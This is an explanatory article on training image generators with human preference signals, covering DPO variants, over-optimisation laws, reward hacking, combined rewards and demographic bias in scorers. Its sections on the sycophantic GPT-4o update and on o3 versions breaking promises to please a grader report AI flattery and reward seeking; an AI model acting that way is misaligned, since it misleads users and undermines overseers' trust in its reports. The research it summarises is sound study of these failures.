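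In direct comparisons on single rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. It reached 98% on GenEval in about 1,000 rounds of training, whereas Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 95%. DiffusionNFT's starting score of 24% exaggerates the improvement, because Zheng and colleagues had switched off classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that runs the generator with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference. With guidance, the same generator starts at 63%.

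They also trained one generator on five rewards, including PickScore and HPSv2.1. It scored higher than the original generator with guidance on two rewards not used in training, ImageReward (1.49 versus 0.85) and UnifiedReward (3.49 versus 3.03). No people judged the images. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) has since extended the method to generators that predict an average velocity over a stretch of the denoising process.

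### DPO for diffusion models

All of these training methods require a scorer. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues developed, learns directly from recorded pairs of images, as DPO does for text. It needs the same log ratio between the trained generator and the starting model,

log(π(z₀|x) / π_ref(z₀|x))

for both images. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) explains the obstacle, which is that this ratio involves every denoising path that could have produced the image. The derivation gets around it in three moves.

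First, it replaces the image with a complete path. The probability of a path is a product of step probabilities, so the log ratio becomes a sum:

Σ_t log(π(z_{t−1}|z_t, x) / π_ref(z_{t−1}|z_t, x)).

Second, the method needs a path for each recorded image. The dataset doesn't contain one, and another generator may have made the image. The method therefore adds noise to the finished image, as in ordinary training, and treats the result as a point on the path.

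Third, it uses the shape of the steps. Both models draw step t from normal distributions with the same spread s but different centres, μ and μ_ref. Because the added noise ε is known, the correct centre m is known as well. Averaged over correct steps, the log ratio is

(‖m − μ_ref‖² − ‖m − μ‖²) / (2s²).

Each centre depends on the noise prediction through the same linear formula. The difference between two centres is therefore a constant times the difference between two noise predictions, and the log ratio becomes

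w_t · (‖ε − ε_ref‖² − ‖ε − ε_θ‖²),

where ε_θ and ε_ref are the noise predictions of the two models and w_t is a weight for the step. So an image has become more probable, by this measure, if the trained generator removes noise from it more accurately than the starting model does.

Let d be the trained generator's squared error on an image minus the starting model's. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(−β · T · w_t · (d_chosen − d_rejected)).

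Computing all T steps for every pair would be slow, so training uses one random step and multiplies by T. This adds another approximation, because the average over steps should come before the logarithm. The table shows the loss when both of the starting model's errors are 0.100 and β · T · w_t is 100.

| Generator | Error on chosen image | Error on rejected image | Implied chance of this choice | Loss |
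|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Better on chosen, worse on rejected | 0.095 | 0.104 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Worse on both | 0.105 | 0.120 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

The loss is lowest in the last row, although the generator has become worse at denoising the image people liked, because it has become even worse at denoising the other one. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) documents this weakness in real training, where the error on preferred images can keep rising while the pictures gradually become oversaturated and distorted. It proposes a safeguard for the preferred image.

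Wallace and colleagues found that people preferred Stable Diffusion XL's images after the model was trained with their method, Diffusion-DPO. The evidence for most later refinements comes from automatic scores. For instance, *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that its changes to Diffusion-DPO raised PickScore by 0.57 and ImageReward by 0.33 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It is unclear whether users would notice gains of this size.

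### Single labels and circular preferences

Many products record only whether a user liked an image, not which of two images they preferred. Diffusion-KTO, from 2024, learns from such thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels. It uses the same kind of implied score as Diffusion-DPO, but compares each image with a baseline instead of a second image. Training raises the scores of liked images above the baseline and lowers those of disliked images below it. Diffusion-KTO could learn directly from the good-or-bad labels that Lee and colleagues collected in 2023, which Diffusion-DPO could use only after they were made into pairs.

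*Towards General Preference Alignment* drops Diffusion-DPO's assumption that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which can't represent a cycle. Suppose people prefer image A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 70% to 30%. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three images the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair.

The alternative treats training as a game between two generators, each trained to make images that people prefer to the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither generator can win more often by alone changing which images it makes. In the example, a generator that always makes A loses 70% of the time to one that always makes C. A generator that makes each image a third of the time can't be expected to lose more than half the time, because any of the three images wins half of its comparisons against the mixture. The full method also applies a KL penalty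 to both generators for moving away from the starting model.

In practice, the generator is trained against its own previous version. It makes eight images for each prompt, and software picks the best and the worst. The loss is close to Diffusion-DPO's, but it measures improvement relative to both the starting model and the previous version. Weighting the two equally worked best. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the trained Stable Diffusion XL beat the original in 77.7% of comparisons, averaged over five automatic scorers, while a version trained with DPO on fresh images won 74.2%.

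This doesn't show that the method handles circular preferences. Training used the same five scorers to pick the best and worst of the eight images by average ranking, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. The improvement may come simply from keeping the previous version as a second point of reference.

### How the methods compare

The methods differ in what they need and in how they tend to fail.

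| Method | Feedback it needs | New images during training | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | Any scorer | None | n images for every request | Can't improve the generator |
| ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp | A scorer with a gradient | Yes | Memory | Exploits the scorer quickly |
| Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | Any scorer | Yes, in groups | Making and storing many denoising paths | Needs a random sampler |
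| DiffusionNFT | Any scorer | Yes, in groups | Making many images | Collapses if the sampling generator changes too fast |
| Diffusion-DPO | Recorded pairs | Not in its basic form | Low | Can get worse at the preferred images |
| Diffusion-KTO | Single labels | Not in its basic form | Low | Never sees two images compared |

Flow-GRPO used 24 A800 GPUs, and DanceGRPO used 32 H800 GPUs for its flow-matching image generators. Xue and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods, each time using either HPSv2.1 or CLIP as the only scorer.

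| Method | HPSv2.1 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| DPO with fresh images | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

ReFL raised the score almost as much as DanceGRPO, so reinforcement learning has little advantage in raising the score when the scorer is differentiable, and is more useful when it isn't. These numbers measure only how far each method raised the score it was trained to raise, so a method that exploits the scorer would also do well.

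DPO scored surprisingly low in Xue and colleagues' test. When Liu and colleagues gave several methods groups of fresh images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DPO was second only to Flow-GRPO. They also found that DPO was sensitive to β and that training collapsed when β was too small. Its low score in Xue and colleagues' test may therefore reflect the settings more than the method.

Fresh images improved DPO in Liu and colleagues' tests, just as fresh answers do for text. But DPO still did worse than Flow-GRPO on images, whereas in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments with a language model, DPO with fresh answers did at least as well as GRPO. One reason may be that DPO learned from only the best and worst image in each group of 24, while Flow-GRPO learned from all of them. Another may be the approximations in Diffusion-DPO, which DPO for text doesn't need.

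Training only on the best images does poorly. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Stable Diffusion XL trained this way beat the original model in only 43% of comparisons on Pick-a-Pic prompts. The paper attributes this to the rough training images, which the generator had made in just 10 steps. Training with DPO on equally rough images still improved the generator, presumably because DPO had bad examples to compare with the good ones.

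Xue and colleagues, several of whom work at ByteDance, wrote in May 2025 that production image generators relied mostly on DPO and ReFL. Earlier forms of reinforcement learning had been too unstable for large-scale use. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes rapid growth from mid-2025 in research on Flow-GRPO and related methods, including for video, speech and 3D objects, so commercial practice may have changed.

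## What goes wrong when a generator is optimised against a preference model?

A preference model only estimates what people like, so a generator trained to score highly learns from the model's mistakes as well as its correct judgments. Over-optimisation means raising the score past the point where people's real satisfaction stops rising. Researchers call it reward hacking when the generator exploits a specific flaw in the score. Bai and colleagues saw the scores of two preference models diverge during training, which suggested that part of the apparent gain was an error. Measuring changes in real quality is harder because it takes a very large number of human judgments.

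### A law for over-optimisation in text

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by replacing the people with a model. The researchers treated the scores of a "gold" preference model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project, as the measure of true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy preference models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a generator against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

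The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, the gain in gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. If α = 1 and β = 0.1 for best-of-n selection, the gain is d − 0.1d², which peaks at d = 5, where its slope, 1 − 0.2d, is zero.

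| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Initial trend (αd) | Loss (βd²) | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |

These coefficients are only for illustration, since selection would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach d = 5. The largest real test used 60,000 answers, or a d of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, so this test checked the formula's predictions beyond the results used to choose it.

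With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With selection, it falls to zero at twice the peak distance. Reinforcement learning also moves the generator much further from its starting point for the same gain, so equal KL divergences don't mean equal amounts of optimisation when the methods differ.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers are always better in the training data, for example, the proxy will keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra length stops helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average, so choosing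 higher-scoring answers still improves quality, though by less than the scores suggest.

Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from the training but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. The formula may explain why Bai and colleagues' weekly retraining helped. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh proxy of the same quality, the final gain increases by βd log k. This comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and must fail if the rounds become too short.

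### How much optimisation the data can support

The same law describes DPO, which has no separate preference model. The 2024 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fitted the reinforcement learning formula to win rates judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

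√min(log M, K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no reason to prefer any other answer. If the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M answers is on average at most σ√(2 log 2M) better than a typical one. That ceiling is 3.9σ for a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ for a million. The KL limit, K, sets a second ceiling of σ√(2K). K should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

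Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to log M fitted almost equally well, but the results clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or its square root. As in Gao and colleagues' work, no people judged the answers.

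### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

People may also approve of answers that are bad for them, and a gold model doesn't reveal this problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

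OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The usual tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

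This differs from the failure that Gao and colleagues measured. The ratings came from real users, so the problem was not simply that a proxy had misjudged what people would choose. Collecting more ratings of the same kind could have made the problem worse. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out this gap between people's labels and their actual intentions.

### Models that learn to please their grader

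A language model may also learn that something is grading it and aim for the grader's approval. This is hard to detect, because such a model behaves exactly as its developers want whenever the grader rewards what they want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished seeking the grader's approval from doing what developers want by changing what a model believed about its grader.

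The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that made opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. They repeated the experiment with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning.

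| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behaviour depended far more on its estimate of the grader's preferences. Across 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotes, models also tended to follow the grader's preference more as training went on, though the trend varied between tests. In a separate experiment, an open model that had learned to cheat on tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences as the unmodified model.

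The versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaves. In addition, the grader in the promise test rewarded completed tasks and was not a model of human preferences. But a preference model is also a grader, and a generator that has learned to target its score would do well in training without any visible warning. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and warned that their laws might not hold for models that could.

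### How image generators exploit their scores

The exploits documented in image generators are simpler, and many are easy to see. Black and colleagues trained a generator to draw a given number of animals, with a vision-language model checking the result. The generator learned to write something resembling the number into the picture, which fooled the checker, instead of drawing that many animals.

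Different scorers lead to different faults. *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation* (2024) reports that extreme optimisation against ImageReward added fine-grained noise, while HPSv2.1 led to repeated objects and saturated colours, and PickScore tended to produce muted colours. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports excessive detail and noise in images from generators trained with ReFL and DRaFT, which follow the score's gradient. Optimisation can also make images less varied. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024), generators trained with DDPO and AlignProp converged on similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight.

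*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compared four scores on one generator, Janus-Pro: HPS, a scorer trained on human preferences; Grounding DINO, an object detector; ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO.

Training with HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that followed the prompt less closely. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. All four settings produced structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

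The researchers then tested whether the scorers could recognise such faults, using 202 pairs of images for the same prompt, one with visible faults and one without them. HPS scored the image without them higher in 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance, and the aesthetics predictor did so in only 42%. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. ImageReward did best among the existing scorers, with 68% accuracy, counting ties as half correct.

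The remedy, ArtifactReward, is a small vision-language model that is asked whether an image contains unrealistic faults. The image's score is the probability that the model answers "no". The researchers had software repeatedly rewrite the question, rather than training the model itself, until the answers separated sound from faulty images in a set of about 200. ArtifactReward reached 80% on the pairs.

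Hong and colleagues added this score to the others during training. The table shows how GPT-4o graded images from the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro.

| Training reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
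| HPS, Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

HPS alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic. ArtifactReward more than reversed the loss of realism but removed much of the aesthetic gain, partly because the colours were less exaggerated. On the smaller, 1-billion-parameter version, even HPS alone raised all three grades, so the damage depends on how good the generator was initially. The realism grades may also be unreliable, because GPT-4o had done little better than chance at spotting impossible bodies in the tests by Parthasarathy and colleagues.

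### Preference alone on leading open generators

The Arena study, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, tested over-optimisation on stronger generators and with far more human data. Ban and colleagues built a preference model by adding a single output layer to the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B and training it on about 5 million Arena votes. They slightly altered the colours of the training images and added noise to make the preference model rely less on low-level pixel details. They then used DiffusionNFT to train two open-weight generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4.

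The main measure was how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained generator's image to the original generator's, over 1,000 prompts from Arena users. Gemini saw each pair in both orders. With the preference model as the only reward, the trained FLUX.2-dev won 51% of comparisons, so training barely improved it overall. With PickScore as the only reward, it won 46%. The trained Ideogram 4 won 27%, although its training included an extra reward for rendering text correctly.

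As FLUX.2-dev was trained against Arena's preference model, its preference score kept rising. Its images stayed at least as attractive as the original model's, but they left out more and more of what the prompts requested. This can happen because, in a single score, a gain in beauty can make up for a missing object.

Rewarding only faithfulness was worse. FLUX.2-dev then won 37% of comparisons, with washed-out detail and missing styles and scenery.

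### Combining preference with questions and vetoes

The remedy is to add other rewards to the preference score in steps. Each row of the table shows how often the trained FLUX.2-dev beats the original version, with Gemini as the judge.

| Training reward | With Arena's preference model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% |
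| The same, with constraints on all prompts | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| The same, with constraints on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| The same, with detectors | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0% | 62.6% |

To compute the faithfulness reward, a Gemini model first split each of 10,000 training prompts into an average of about 18 yes/no questions, one for each object, attribute, relation or style. During training, Qwen3.6-27B answered them for every image, and the reward was the share of "yes" answers. Some questions depend on others, so if the picture has no hat, a question about the hat's colour automatically counts as "no".

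These questions reward what is present in an image, so a generator can score higher by adding too much. One prompt was for children's toys that appeared only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The trained generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table, which made the toys easier to recognise.

Constraint questions, such as whether the background is plain or whether the image is free of prominent objects that the prompt didn't request, discourage such additions. But many users welcome some invention, so the researchers had Gemini label each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and applied the constraint reward only to the strict ones, about 31% of the total. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is open. When the researchers applied constraints to every prompt, the generator also removed harmless background detail.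 Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with Gemini 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

The researchers then inspected 205 failures of the generator trained with these three rewards and found two recurring faults. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it tended towards a photographic style when the prompt asked for a different one. When asked for a scene in the style of the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow, for example, it produced something closer to a photograph.

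Each fault has its own detector. Qwen can recognise garbled text from the image alone, but "too photographic" is a matter of degree, so for that fault it compares the image with one the original generator made for the same prompt. This detector applies only when the prompt calls for a style other than photography. Limiting when detectors apply in this way raised the win rate from 55.9% to 63.5%.

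A detector can only cancel a reward. The software first converts each type of reward to z, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the batch. The preference part then becomes

z_pref − v · max(z_pref, 0),

where v is 1 if any applicable detector finds its fault and 0 otherwise. The total reward adds the faithfulness score and, for strict prompts, the constraint score, all with equal weight.

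Suppose a strict prompt asks for a storybook illustration and the generator makes a beautiful image that looks like a photograph. The image scores 1.5 for preference, 0.4 for faithfulness and −0.2 for constraints, a total of 1.7. The detector for photographic style sets v to 1, so the preference part becomes 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 and the total falls to 0.2. If the preference score had been −0.8, it would have stayed at −0.8.

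An image without the fault keeps its preference score but gets no extra reward, because any positive reward gives the generator something new to exploit. Rewarding images for satisfying the detectors instead gave a win rate of only 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto. These figures favour the veto over the added reward, but they don't show that detectors improve images overall, since the version without them won 64.2%. The version with detectors did win more of its comparisons because of clean text and faithfulness.

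The two versions mostly failed on different prompts. One clearly lost on 204 and the other on 234, with only 92 in common. The researchers had trained a small set of added parameters and left the originals unchanged, so they could average the two sets of changes without further training. Averaging raised the win rate from 64.2% to 66.0%, which is within the margin of error. However, it also helped with PickScore and on MMRB2 prompts, where the win rate rose from 56.3% to 60.1%. Averaging two stages of the same run helped less.

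For Ideogram 4, faithfulness questions raised the win rate from 27% to 40%, and constraints on strict prompts raised it to 55%. The researchers saw no clear new exploits, so they did not add detectors.

### What people thought of the results

Arena visitors also compared the trained generators with other models in blind votes. FLUX.2-dev's Arena score rose from 1,133 to 1,202, a 69-point gain that corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. Each score has a margin of about 13 or 14 points, so the improvement is well beyond chance. Ideogram 4 rose from 1,204 to 1,224, the highest score of any open model at the time, but this 20-point gain is less certain because the new score has a margin of 13 points.

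These votes are the strongest evidence in the study, but they cover only the combined methods. The evidence that training on preference alone fails comes from the judgments of language models, which sometimes disagreed. GPT-5.4 gave FLUX.2-dev trained only with PickScore a win rate of 52%, while Gemini gave it 46%. GPT-5.4 gave Ideogram 4 trained with preference and faithfulness 58%, while Gemini gave it 40%. Both judges gave the combined methods win rates above 50%.

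Training the preference model on more votes brought diminishing returns, which fits the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues describe. The full method worked nearly as well with far fewer training prompts. With PickScore, the averaged generator won 61.5% with 1,000 prompts and 62.6% with 10,000.

Ban and colleagues tested only two original generators and ran each experiment with a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. Nobody checked the faithfulness questions by hand. The reported win rates may be slightly high, because the researchers chose the best of five stages of each run using the same 1,000 prompts they used to measure those rates.

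### Other remedies

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, but it requires knowing when quality has peaked. The preference score can't show this because it keeps rising, so a developer needs fresh human votes or an independent judge. Early stopping also doesn't help if the run has no good stopping point. The 51% and 27% in the Arena study were already the best results from their runs, and the PickScore version was below 50% at the first check.

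A KL penalty limits how far the generator moves from its starting model. In the text experiments of Gao and colleagues, it worked like early stopping, because the gold score depended only on the KL divergence reached, with or without the penalty. They warned that this might depend on the training settings. For images, Flow-GRPO needed the penalty but DanceGRPO did not. *iADD* (2026) reports that a KL penalty made reward hacking less likely but still gave worse results than the paper's own method, which does not use one.

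Reward hacking gets worse as training continues, so a fair comparison of these methods has to account for how far each has raised the reward. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) therefore compares generators that have reached the same reward, and measures drift and variety over 64 images per prompt.

Using several scorers helps when they have different weaknesses. Adding CLIP to HPSv2.1 helped DanceGRPO, but Hong and colleagues still saw distorted objects when they combined HPS with Grounding DINO, because neither scorer reliably penalised the distortion. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that some prompts allow much higher scores than others, so using the same target score for every prompt pushes the generator beyond what a good image can score on some of them.

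One method sets a separate target for each prompt. The generator makes many images, and software keeps those that no other image matches or beats on every score. Suppose three images score (0.9, 0.4), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.7) on two scorers. The first two are kept, and the third is discarded because the second beats it on both scores. Training then moves the scores of weaker images towards those of the images kept. A vision-language model also checks for early signs of collapse, removes the scorer responsible and restores an earlier version of the generator.

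This method won nearly 80% of the time in human evaluations, but only 17% of its images improved on all four scorers at once, compared with 48% on two, which shows how often the scorers conflict.

Another approach is to discount tiny differences in score, which GRPO can amplify when it divides by the spread within a group. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, replace this calculation with

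A = sign(Δr) · |Δr|^(1+γ),

where Δr is an image's score minus the group's average and γ is a positive number. If γ is 1, a difference one tenth as large has one hundredth of the effect. The scores are then rescaled across the whole batch. With this change, FLUX.1-dev reached 67% on GenEval, while ordinary DanceGRPO training reduced it to 54%.

Over-optimisation can occur even without training. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) steered FLUX.1-dev during denoising with a reward for blueness. The images turned blue but lost the artist or the candles specified in the prompt. Damping the reward kept both and still gave a very blue picture.

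### Faults that nobody has seen yet

Detectors like those in the Arena study can't be relied on to catch new kinds of fault, because someone first has to notice and describe each one. Training against the new reward may then produce a different fault. Repeating the inspection after each round would help, but only with faults that appear often enough to stand out among a few hundred failures.

ArtifactReward uses a broader question, about unrealistic faults in general, so it covers more problems. It improved realism with every combination of rewards that Hong and colleagues tried. But its instructions are to disregard deliberate artistic styles, so it would probably not penalise a flawless photograph when the user had asked for a watercolour.

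A KL penalty doesn't require a list of faults, but it restricts improvements as well as damage. Fresh human comparisons can also reveal new problems if people notice and dislike them. With GPT-4o, the users who tried the update mostly liked it, and the only warning came from testers who couldn't say exactly what was wrong. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over such impressions, even when the measurements look good.

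## Whose tastes do image preference models encode?

Suppose that 60% of people prefer a photographic rendering of a prompt and 40% prefer a painted one. In the Bradley–Terry model, the photograph's score is then higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A generator that maximises the score makes a photograph every time, even though 40% of people would prefer a painting. A KL penalty with weight β counters this by keeping the generator closer to its starting distribution. If the starting generator makes both styles equally often, the best generator makes 60% photographs when β is 1, but 98% when β is 0.1.

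Always making photographs is defensible because it gives a random user the style they prefer 60% of the time, compared with 52% for a 60–40 mixture. But the same 40% of users never get the style they prefer, and the score doesn't measure how much they mind.

### Averaging over hidden differences

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the preference model, such as who the annotator was. They prove that a Bradley–Terry preference model trained on data with hidden context ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each output by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of outputs is equally likely to be compared.

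Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The preference model therefore learns to score such answers higher, even though the information matters so much to the poorer minority that including it would be better for users on average. They also prove that no method can always recover this average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

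Strong objections can disappear in the same way. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 90% of people slightly prefer output B to output A, valuing B at 1 and A at 0.5. The other 10% find B offensive, valuing B at −10 and A at 0.5. B wins 56% of comparisons and gets the higher score, although its average value is −0.1 and A's is 0.5.

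The score can also favour a compromise that few people want. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of readers who differ in how much they value summaries of various lengths.

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value but beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons. Although this margin is tiny, a generator that simply maximises the score would always write medium summaries.

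Borda count also depends on which alternatives are compared. Shirali and colleagues show that adding a third output that is nobody's favourite can reverse the order of the first two. The mixture of generators in an image dataset can therefore affect which styles score highest, and collecting more data from the same mixture doesn't remove this effect. Shirali and colleagues partially correct DPO by using pairs of comparisons known to come from the same person.

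Maximising average value gives more weight to people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous.

### Attractive faces

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* traces a preference for attractive faces from annotators to reward models to generated images. In the first experiment, 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces, then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs of real people.

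Comparing only the two photographs largely removes differences in image quality. Participants still tended to rank the more attractive person higher, even when the instructions asked them to judge "image fidelity/quality". The tendency was stronger when the instructions asked for their aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

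The researchers then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. They matched less attractive real faces against more attractive generated ones, and the generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. When they reversed the selection, the more attractive real faces led by only 12 Elo points, but the attractiveness gap was also much smaller (10 points instead of 34). The researchers chose these pairings to show that a leaderboard could be vulnerable, so the 124 points are not an estimate of the error in Arena's ratings.

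To test the scorers, the researchers edited 100 faces with software, changing one of 40 attributes at a time. The table shows how closely each scorer's output followed the strength of the attractiveness edits.

| Scorer | Correlation with attractiveness | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractiveness |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractiveness |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractiveness |
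| MPS | 0.49 | Attractiveness |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

Attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlates for CLIP or the aesthetics predictor, which suggests that the bias came from the preference data. An edit may change more than the intended attribute, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness on unedited photographs, at 0.35 in each of two datasets. The "attractive" labels in those datasets are the opinions of particular annotators.

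ImageReward may be less affected because its annotators followed written criteria and rated each image before ranking the set, but the study didn't test these explanations separately.

One remedy is to correct the score afterwards. If S is the original score and A the face's attractiveness as predicted by another network, the adjusted score is

S + β₀ · A + β₁.

Software chooses the two constants so that the adjusted score contains as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original. In tests with four scorers and five generators, the correlation between score and attractiveness was as high as 0.35 before the correction and never above 0.11 afterwards. The correction inherits any bias in the attractiveness predictor, and it would be wrong for prompts that ask for an attractive person. Asking annotators to judge quality instead of appeal reduces the attractiveness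 bias in the data itself but doesn't eliminate it.

### Who appears in the picture

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, examined how optimising an image for a score affects the people shown in it. They used ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise until the score rises. For a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", they first found starting noise that produced, say, an Asian woman, and then raised the score. An automatic classifier, based on portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender, labelled the images before and after.

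| Score that ReNO raised | Non-White people who became White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

People who were White at the start almost always stayed White. When the researchers lowered the score instead, non-White people were more likely to keep their apparent race. The classifier uses CLIP and can make mistakes, but these alone are unlikely to explain the difference between raising and lowering the score.

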